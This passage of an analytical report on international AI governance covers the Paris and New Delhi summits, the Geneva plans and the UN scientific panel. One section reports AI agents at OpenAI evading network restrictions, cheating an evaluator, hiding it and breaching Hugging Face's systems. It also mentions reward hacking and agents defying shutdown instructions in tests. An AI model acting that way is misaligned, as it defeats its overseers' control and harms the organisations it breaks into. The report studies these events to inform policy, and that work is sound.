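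Five months later, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) gave the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She wrote that Britain agreed with much of the statement and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. She added that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation, which would have to fit into a "broader global approach to AI security", so Britain was, at least on paper, asking for more governance.

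The criticism was fair, because the statement has no discussion of national security and no procedure for turning its priorities into rules. Campos and Touzet thought the refusal could show a willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy, and pointed to Britain's continued spending on its safety institute. But "national security" is narrower than what governments discussed at Bletchley. It covers cyberattacks and weapons, and may or may not include a model that escapes its developers' control. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

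Others suspected that Britain was following Washington. The Times reported that Downing Street appeared to have sided with the Americans. Tasioulas and his colleagues attributed the decision to strategic alignment with the United States and a preference for less precautionary regulation than the EU's. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the decision, telling the BBC that it would keep open opportunities to work with American partners. The prime minister's spokesman said the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". That is hard to believe, because Axios had reported the likely American refusal a day earlier.

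Anonymous sources gave conflicting explanations for Britain's refusal. One person close to the government suggested to the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", almost the reverse of the official complaint. The statement restricts so little that it is hard to see what this meant. It may have meant the commitment to sustainability, but Britain joined the summit's separate coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. Another British source, cited by PYMNTS, mentioned specific language that Britain had been unable to amend, which at least fits with how early the text was settled. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

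Britain's official explanation is probably true but incomplete. Signing a weak statement would not have stopped Britain from doing more on security, so its weakness alone is an odd reason to refuse, especially when refusing would embarrass the French host. The wish to stay close to Washington may have been the deciding factor, but the evidence for this is inference and anonymous sources, and the government's stated reasons stayed consistent for months.

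### Does the refusal of a weak text count against a strong one?

The refusals don't show whether either government would accept a limit on frontier AI, because the statement contained none. The statement fails all four tests. China signed it but the United States did not, whereas both had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The text also doesn't restrict any developer or provide for inspections or penalties.

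Across the two Seoul texts and the Paris statement, whether a major power signed seems to have depended more on which government was in power and what else the document contained than on how demanding it was on safety. China stayed out of the more demanding Seoul ministerial statement and joined the Paris one, which would fit a pattern of major powers signing vague texts and avoiding demanding ones. But the United States signed the more specific Seoul text under one president and refused the vaguer Paris statement under the next.

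A vague text that covers many subjects can be harder to sign than a narrow one. In Paris, a government that wanted to cooperate on dangerous models but disliked the wording on inclusion had to accept or reject the whole text. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore argued that trying to restore Bletchley's goals at the next summit, in India, would be a mistake, and that safety and security needed their own negotiations, limited to the most advanced models. He expected Washington to find this less threatening than rules for the whole economy.

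Campos and Touzet had a less drastic suggestion, taken from an Oxford report. Future summits could have one track on frontier AI and another, with a larger group, on public benefits. If that failed, they thought a new forum might be necessary, and they cited the 1955 Geneva conference on nuclear technology as a precedent. Scientists from rival states met there to share knowledge about civilian uses, which helped open discussions about nuclear safety during the Cold War. This precedent makes the French emphasis on benefits look less harmful, since talks about opportunity can bring together people who later negotiate about danger. But the French organisers moved technical experts to the margins of their summit, when such experts had been central to the Geneva conference.

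### How people judged the summit

The most severe critics spoke out before the summit opened. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, and its head, Max Tegmark, complained that the leaked draft "fails to even mention these risks", as Free Malaysia Today's *World leaders seek elusive common ground at Paris AI summit* (2025) reported. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, afterwards called the summit a "missed opportunity", and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it had revealed "deep fractures" in international AI governance.

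Supporters thought the change of subject was overdue. The eTrade for all commentary praised the summit for moving from speculative long-term risks to jobs, market power and the public good, and called it "a triumph of clarity and purpose". Tasioulas and his colleagues also welcomed the shift from existential threats to human rights, sustainability and work. But they too saw a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

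The strongest defence of the Paris summit is that it widened participation. Dozens of countries that had not taken part at Bletchley signed a common text, and any global treaty would eventually need many of them. Dennis and colleagues had anticipated both this advantage and the danger that a wider scope would dilute the work on safety.

The claim that Paris gave proper attention to present harms is weaker. Governments responded to AI's effects on jobs and energy mostly by arranging to study them, and Caroli found no substantial commitments on the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh noticed that discussion of current harms was muted as well. France's defenders would have a better case if it had set aside catastrophic risk in return for firm rules on labour or consumer protection. The money went to data centres and computing, and some of it will have intensified the race that safety advocates feared.

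Dennis and colleagues offer a fairer standard, because they defined success before anyone knew the result. They hoped for a secure future for the series, senior engagement from both the United States and China, and progress on earlier safety promises. Both powers sent senior representatives, but only China signed. The promises got no official follow-up. The statement's list of coming events does not include another summit, and some European officials told Caroli's think tank that they were considering asking for the summits to end. India was nevertheless expected to host the next one.

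The safety coalition lost the attention of heads of government, but it did not collapse. Scientists continued the safety report, several companies had published their frameworks, and Chinese experts came to Paris to call for cooperation on AI risk. China had also set up a body in answer to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute. A treaty needs that attention from leaders, although technical cooperation can continue for a time without it.

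## What did the New Delhi summit agree, and why did the US sign this time?

A year after refusing the Paris statement, the United States signed the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026, as did China and the United Kingdom. The signatories did not agree to limit anything, and in most of the text governments simply take note of voluntary projects. The United States probably signed because the declaration left out almost everything it had reportedly disliked in Paris, and because it promoted the spread of AI, which American companies want to sell. It may also have signed to improve relations with India.

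### What the declaration contains

India called its event the AI Impact Summit and opened it to about 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by researchers who attended, describes it as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Abhishek Singh, a lead organiser, listed three goals in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026): using AI to empower people and promote innovation, presenting India as the world's provider of AI services, and widening access to computing power, data and algorithms.

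Seven working groups, which the organisers called "chakras", prepared the summit. The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact has a section for each group, and every section mentions at least one project or document. The table is based on the text in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026).

| Pillar | What governments noted or recognised |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | A charter on wider access to basic AI resources |
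| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful AI uses for others to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared library of tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of research institutions that use AI |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons on AI adoption |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
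| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

The signatories did not promise to fund, join or use any of these. They used the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. The closest they came to a commitment was in the final sentence, where they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

Only the section on secure and trusted AI touches on danger. In it, governments called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational" to public trust and wrote that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, but did not specify those aspects. In response, they pointed to voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation".

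The organisers had described something more ambitious. In the week before the summit, Transformer reported that the working group on this subject, led by Brazil and Japan, was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and would produce both the shared library and a "global governance framework for AI". The declaration replaces "Safe" with "Secure" and contains no governance framework, unless the guidance note is what remains of it. These changes were made before the leaders met in New Delhi. *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (Council of the European Union, 2026), a draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, is almost word for word the same as the final text. It was already marked as revised, so the main bargaining must have taken place earlier.

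The number of signatories grew after the summit. On 21 February, Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, and by 26 February Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries. In March, the Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) gave the total as 91 countries and organisations, which some writers have since misreported as 91 countries.

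According to the embassy's list, the United States, the United Kingdom and China all signed, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Governments with so little in common could sign the same text partly because it required nothing of them.

### What the companies promised

On 19 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Leading frontier AI companies and Indian companies such as Sarvam made the commitments, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Vaishnaw called them "a set of voluntary commitments", Asianet Newsable reported.

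The companies promised to study how people use their AI systems and to publish anonymised, aggregated findings. The Asia Group, a consultancy, gives the deadline as the next summit, which is firmer than anything the governments accepted. Singh had told Transformer that he wanted the kind of data Anthropic already publishes, so that governments could plan training for workers. The companies also promised to improve how they test AI systems in different languages and cultures.

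The promised usage data might show governments which jobs are changing, and the promised tests in more languages might expose safeguards that work well only in English. But unlike the companies' promise in Seoul, neither promise restricts development, so a company could keep both while building a model it did not know how to control.

### What the Americans said in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. His speech, published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), suggests that the signature did not reflect a change in the US position. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the other governments, adding that AI governance had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people.

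Kratsios welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", but suspected the new names were little more than cosmetic. He complained that too many international forums, including the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, kept up a "general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, which in his view people had abandoned for decades although it could have brought abundance. Like Vance in Paris, he argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects the companies already in the lead, and added that it shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

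He said public trust required rules that safeguard the public interest, and he wanted Congress to pass a national framework that would protect children, workers and intellectual property, among other things. But he objected to rules from outside the country. He warned governments against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", though the declaration his own government signed is arguably purely symbolic.

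Kratsios used much of the speech to sell American AI. He told countries that real "AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best available technology, which he said was American, instead of trying to build everything themselves. He announced finance for developing countries that import American AI, a scheme to include partner countries' companies in the exports, and a branch of the Peace Corps that would send technical volunteers. The declaration suited this pitch because its signatories praised the "wide-scale adoption" of AI and promised to respect national sovereignty.

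### How the four declarations compare

Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) wrote after the summit that the New Delhi text does not use "risk" or "safety". She is right, and the word "safe" doesn't appear either. The table compares the text with the main declaration from each earlier summit. The word counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but leave out titles, annexes and lists of signatories. The Seoul counts are for the leaders' declaration, as reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

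| Declaration | Countries | US signed | China signed | "Risk" | "Safety" | Dated commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | 18 | 12 | To meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 | Yes | No | 4 | 8 | None |
| Paris, 2025 | 58, later 61 | No | Yes | 1 | A few | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 86, later 89 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | None |

The low figure for Seoul is slightly misleading, because the ministers' statement a day later contains "risk" 22 times. In that statement, the ministers also planned to propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit, the only dated aim in the summit series that relates to limits.

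The New Delhi declaration does not mention frontier models, misuse, weapons or loss of control under any name. Word counts are a crude measure of concern, because governments can discuss a danger without calling it a risk, but the count is not misleading here. Brookings' researchers are right that safety was discussed elsewhere at the summit. Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report, and several organisations held discussions on testing and evaluation, but heads of government did not have to engage with any of this to endorse the declaration.

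The New Delhi Declaration scores the same as Bletchley's on the four tests. Both powers signed, and the text has no limits, no verification and no penalty. But it is less useful as a basis for a treaty, because the Bletchley signatories had at least agreed that catastrophic harm was possible, and a negotiator could have cited that agreement.

### Did more countries sign because the text asked for less?

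The raw numbers in the table are poor evidence that more signatories joined as the declarations became weaker, although they seem to show that pattern. Bletchley had few signatories because Britain had kept the guest list short, and all the guests signed the strongest language on risk in the series.

Following the same countries from one summit to the next gives a fairer comparison. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 were on the Canadian government's list for Paris, and 26 are on the Indian embassy's list for New Delhi. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia are on the New Delhi list but were not on the Paris one. Nigeria was only on the Paris list, and Turkey is on neither. The Paris text already had almost no safety content, so a further cut in safety language can't explain why five countries returned.

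The topics that Washington reportedly objected to in Paris better explain why the United States signed in New Delhi. They were inclusion, the environment, multilateral cooperation and the UN, and existential risk. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "inclusive" or "sustainable", and it does not name the UN, whose dialogue and scientific panel the Paris signatories had backed. It treats energy as a matter of efficiency. It still mentions international cooperation, but alongside a promise to respect national sovereignty. India seems to have removed, or never included, nearly everything that might have stopped the United States from signing.

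British officials had complained that the Paris statement was too weak on governance and national security. The New Delhi text has a few sentences on security and even less on governance, yet Britain signed it. Perhaps the government had lowered its expectations or did not want to offend India. But signing in New Delhi makes its explanation for not signing in Paris less convincing, and strengthens the suspicion that it had followed the US.

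American officials also had a diplomatic reason to sign. At the summit, the United States and India agreed on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group focused on the chip supply chain, according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Fortune (2026) described this as a significant warming in relations after friction over India's purchases of Russian oil. Refusing the host's declaration in the same week would have been awkward. But the United States had been willing to embarrass France, an ally, a year earlier, so good relations would probably not have been enough if the text had contained the same language as the French declaration.

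Indian officials explain the signatures differently. The state broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) described a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and social good, and New India Samachar credited India with advancing "AI for All". Their explanation has some merit, because a declaration about access gave the many countries that will never build a frontier model a reason to sign that the Bletchley declaration would not have given them.

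The consensus on access probably did not go deep, though, because governments committed no resources to it, such as money, chips or computing time. They only took note of a voluntary charter. The Hans India's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* presents the non-binding approach as a way to reconcile the priorities of advanced AI economies with those of developing countries that want the technology. That is probably accurate, and it means the countries that have the technology did not agree to share it. The concrete offers of finance and technical help came from Kratsios, as part of an American export programme.

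Lower demands are therefore the best explanation for the United States' return, and access helps to explain developing countries' interest. Bologa thinks the breadth was "by design", since the declaration's playbooks and principles create no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. A host that needs consensus to get a long list of signatories will tend to drop whatever an important participant dislikes. Safety lost out, but so did the environment and the UN, which suggests that any demanding proposal would struggle in this format.

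Brookings researchers took the American signature as a possible sign of openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. That seems right, and such openness might help with shared research or common testing methods. But the signature is not evidence that the US would accept a binding limit, which Kratsios had ruled out in his speech.

### Proposals to reform the series

The most detailed plan for making the summits substantive again is still the Oxford memo of January 2025, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. It would split each summit into two tracks. The first would cover the governance of advanced AI and admit countries by criteria such as their AI capabilities, their share of expert talent or their legal authority over leading developers. Those developers would also take part, as members or observers. The second track would stay open to many more countries and cover AI in the public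 interest, and the host would set its agenda.

The remaining proposals are meant to stop each host from starting afresh. Countries in the first track would bid to hold the summit and choose the host two years ahead, with some rotation between regions. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, and a small permanent team would carry knowledge from one summit to the next. Between summits, ministers and technical experts would meet to check progress on earlier promises, which nobody did for the Seoul thresholds.

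In July 2026, Velasco, Bengio and their colleagues again argued for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings. Governments have so far made the most progress on choosing hosts. In New Delhi, Swiss president Guy Parmelin announced that Geneva would hold the next summit and said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

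Velasco defended the smaller track to Transformer by asking what incentive an "AI superpower" would have to discuss national security with a country at the opposite end of AI development. She also did not think it made sense to discuss a specific model's "rogue behavior" with every government in the world. However, Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa told Transformer that mainstream discussions of AI had not adequately included the expertise and circumstances of the global south. A track reserved for leading AI countries would exclude others and could make that worse.

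The small track looks like the better starting point for a binding treaty, since a few countries could agree on limits first and invite others to join. But the format would only help if governments wanted to use it, and the United States could join it and reject global governance there too. The memo's recommendations also concern how to run the summits, and would not by themselves give anyone a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

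One governance expert offered Transformer a more modest defence of the summits, arguing that if something bad happens in 2029 and governments agree that they must act, they will be grateful to have a summit already in place. This is a reasonable argument for keeping even a weak forum, although leaders who had spent years discussing AI adoption would have agreed on little about its dangers.

### Geneva, June 2027

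The next summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. In August 2026, the Swiss government set two priorities for it: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The government estimated that the main event would cost about 6 million Swiss francs and said that sponsors would have no influence over the agenda or the political outcome, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to lead the preparations. A series of public consultations and smaller events, called "Road to Geneva", will precede the summit.

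The Swiss plans use the word "safe" again, but apply it to the use of AI, whereas treaty advocates mostly want to restrict its development. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, said in July that Switzerland wanted to stress the participation of developing countries and make AI governance "operational". According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), he spoke the same day for a coalition of about forty countries and named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. The article's account of his remarks does not mention loss of control.

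The agenda could still change. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says the two priorities are open enough to include new developments, and some Swiss politicians want more than the government has promised. In the column *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Andrey (2026), a member of the Swiss parliament, called this a critical moment in human history and demanded a summit that ends with more than a nice group photo. The Federal Council's stated aim is "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches", and the New Delhi summit also produced many of these.

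## Can the UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue prepare the ground for binding limits?

The New Delhi declaration left out the United Nations, which by then had two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue among governments. In September 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, the panel wrote about loss of control more directly than any summit had. A treaty would need a shared account of the danger, which the panel can provide. But the panel is not allowed to recommend limits, the dialogue has no authority to negotiate them, and the United States objects to both bodies. Governments agreed on a climate convention four years after founding a similar panel because they opened separate negotiations, which they have not done for AI.

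### What the General Assembly created

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325, established an expert body called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, fulfilling a promise made the year before in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology policy.

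The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call, gives "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and recommends 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. He has to balance expertise, regions and gender, and he may not pick UN employees or more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation. The first members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

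The General Assembly gave the panel a narrow job. It publishes one summary report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need, and works from existing research. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can write that a safeguard often fails, but not that governments should ban the systems that depend on it. It has no right to test models or demand information from companies.

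The ban on prescribing policy has a sensible purpose. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. If the panel had called for a compute threshold, governments that oppose one would have had a reason to dismiss its science as well.

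Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI. A June draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), "focuses on" the non-military domain, while in the final version both bodies are "limited to" it. A treaty could hardly make the same exclusion, because a model in a military laboratory could escape control like any other, and a threshold that exempted armed forces would tempt governments to move their largest training runs into military laboratories. The exclusion does less harm to a scientific panel, since most of what it has to explain about AI agents applies regardless of who owns them.

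The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight, human rights, open-source models and the shortage of skills and computing power in developing countries. Two diplomats chair each meeting and write a summary that governments do not have to approve.

The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, will hold consultations among governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". This is the only outcome the Assembly asked for that governments must agree on themselves. It is also the resolution's best opening for treaty advocates, because loss of control could be one of those priority areas. But the result will only feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and the Assembly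 may decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the Dialogue so far has a mandate to meet only once more.

### The vote on the panel's members

The Assembly's agreement broke down in February 2026, when it appointed the panel's 40 members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost it 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

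The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on its "core missions", including international peace and security, instead of trying to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The United States signed the New Delhi Declaration in the same month.

The vote hurts the prospects for reaching binding limits through the UN. The United States objected to a body that can only summarise research, so it would presumably object more strongly to one that could restrict its companies. But its stated complaint was about sovereignty and the UN's role. It did not argue that advanced AI is safe, and nothing in its objection rules out an agreement negotiated directly with Beijing. American scientists also take part in the panel without their government's support.

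China's vote for the panel committed it to little, because the panel imposes no duties on anyone. China's representative urged the panel to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the skills and infrastructure for AI. The Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries that speaks jointly with China at the UN, wanted "comprehensive international frameworks", but the reason it gave was fair inclusion in AI governance.

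### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, after about three months of work. The central warning on the *Preliminary Report*'s website is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The members endorsed the report by broad consensus, which did not require each of them to accept every point.

Much of the panel's report covers the benefits of AI and harms that already exist, such as sexual deepfakes and chatbots that reinforce users' delusions. But the panel also wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", wording that governments had not used at a summit since Bletchley. It found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions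 to avoid being shut down. One study the panel cites found that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months.

The report estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A treaty limit on enormous training runs would therefore cover most of the relevant machines when it took effect, even if it bound only these two countries. Other countries would struggle to check compliance. The report finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and it describes the institutions that could do so independently as still "embryonic".

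### The first Dialogue, in Geneva

Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, far more governments took part than at Bletchley. The United States had called the Dialogue an overreach, but it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

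Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who chaired the Geneva meeting with Egriselda López of El Salvador, told IT-Online that it should spark AI's "San Francisco moment". He was presumably referring to the 1945 conference that adopted the UN Charter, which is a treaty. At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of a possible "future agreement", which would have to put safety first, especially for children, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). He also wanted a global mechanism for governing AI, so that everyone would benefit from it.

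The two co-chairs found less to agree on. Their summary, as the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces it, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and above all the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
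- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

None of these concerns loss of control or a limit on what developers may build.

Even this modest list makes governments look more united than they were. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three academics on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares the statements delegations submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. Governments can agree that human rights "must be considered" and still disagree about whether those rights should constrain anyone.

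The academics also found very little in the statements about where governments might deal with AI as a threat to peace or security. They expected real commitments only on access to AI technology. This fits the consultations before the meeting, in which governments ranked capacity-building first while most other participating groups ranked safety first, Tanner and colleagues report.

These priorities are reasonable for countries that will never train a frontier model, and the New Delhi Declaration has the same ones. A universal forum will probably keep returning to access, whatever its scientists write. Access could still help treaty negotiators, because countries without frontier AI might accept inspections and limits in return for a share of the benefits. The co-chairs' four areas of agreement do not include such a bargain.

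### The breach of Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around restrictions on their network access. They communicated between runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The known damage was small. Scientific American reported that, according to Hugging Face, the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but the company had found no sign of changes to its public models.

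The panel published its first thematic brief, which covered the breach, on 21 September, as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said that a real system had now met all three conditions under which researchers had long warned that people could lose control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed the system to do so.

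The panel concluded that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more worrying conclusion was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Training rewards an agent for a score, and the agent may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). More capable agents find more ways to do this and hide it better. The panel therefore thought that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people would keep control of later systems.

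The panel did not predict a catastrophe, or estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It acknowledged that experts disagree about whether human extinction is plausible, but said this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It made no recommendations, but it reviewed practices from other fields, including incident reporting in aviation, independent scrutiny, layered safeguards, legal liability and insurance.

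The brief is most useful for a treaty where it explains why the problem is international. AI failures can cross borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The panel raised the possibility that keeping AI safe is now a question of "collective security", and no longer only of how companies run themselves. A duty to report serious incidents would follow from this, and a framework convention could include one without capping training runs. The brief makes a weaker case for a cap, because it gives no probability of the danger that a doubtful government would have to dispute.

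The panel also depends on other people's investigations. Its brief relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an independent investigation by METR. If the agents had never left OpenAI's own systems, the panel might not have learned of their behaviour unless OpenAI published it, and a treaty could not rest on evidence that companies may withhold.

### Misaligned agents or a careless company?

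Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel blamed the model for OpenAI's failures of design and oversight. The system, they write, "did exactly what it was built to do". They argue that if a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and leaves the rules weak, harmful shortcuts become the logical route. They would rather hold companies liable than base policy on disputed claims about catastrophe, and they suspect that stories of startling machine behaviour help companies advertise their models.

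They are right that some of the panel's language could confuse readers. The panel explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of their group. That wording seems to attribute a motive to the agents, and a language model's written reasoning is weak evidence of a motive.

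But the two sides disagree less about the breach than it seems. An agent that takes harmful shortcuts towards a goal its developer specified badly is close to what most alignment researchers mean by "misaligned". The panel also named poor security as the immediate lesson and traced the agents' behaviour to companies' choices about training and deployment. The two sides disagree mainly over the remedy. Liability works within one country's courts and after the harm, which may be enough for a breach like this one. It would not help much if the loss were larger than any company could pay, an objection the panel itself raised. It also would not reach a developer in a country that chose not to enforce it.

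### Conflicts of interest

The same three critics also object to the panel's opacity. In July they and two colleagues had argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. Doubts about members' interests go back to the vote in February. Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions and a managing role at a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted for the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

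The Assembly had anticipated part of the problem by requiring candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members to keep disclosing them. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it does not exclude people who work for AI companies. It also encourages companies to help fund the panel and the Dialogue, provided their contributions are public.

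The UN's answer concerns the panel's independence from governments and UN officials. According to the September press release, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings need no UN review or approval. The preliminary report adds that the members represent no government or other organisation. Readers can learn little from these assurances about whether a member gains from the industry's success, and would learn more from public disclosures. The September brief does at least question how the leading developers train their agents, which one would not expect from a panel that companies had captured, though this will not reassure critics who think that alarm about AI is good advertising for the companies.

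### What the climate panel did, and what it could not do

People who hope the UN can prepare a treaty often have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio named the IPCC as the inspiration for the report that the Bletchley governments commissioned. Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992.

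| Step | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| UN founds a scientific panel | 1988 | August 2025 |
| General Assembly asks it to consider elements of a treaty | December 1988 | No |
| First report | 1990 | July 2026 (preliminary) |
| Who approves the main findings | Governments | The panel's own members |
| General Assembly opens treaty negotiations | December 1990 | No |
| Framework convention | May 1992 | None |

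The IPCC's first contribution was a government-approved account of the science. In 1990 the IPCC was certain that human emissions were increasing the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, but it expected to wait a decade or more before observations showed the resulting warming unequivocally. Governments concluded a convention anyway. A framework convention doesn't need that much certainty, so there is less reason to worry that the AI panel's refusal to estimate probabilities will block an agreement.

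Government approval is slow and lets governments water down the wording. The AI panel avoided both problems and published its brief within about two months of the breach, but this also means that no government has accepted its findings. The United States had pressed for the climate panel to be intergovernmental, and an American negotiator in 1991 could not easily disown a summary that American officials had approved. Today's administration can say that it voted against the AI panel from the start.

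The IPCC also did work that the AI panel's mandate discourages or does not provide for. It listed possible elements of a climate convention because the General Assembly had asked it to. Later it wrote the methods countries use to count their emissions, and without these nobody could have compared one country's reports with another's. An AI treaty would need something similar for counting training computation. The AI panel could summarise research on how to do this, but it would need a new instruction from the Assembly to draw up the standard.

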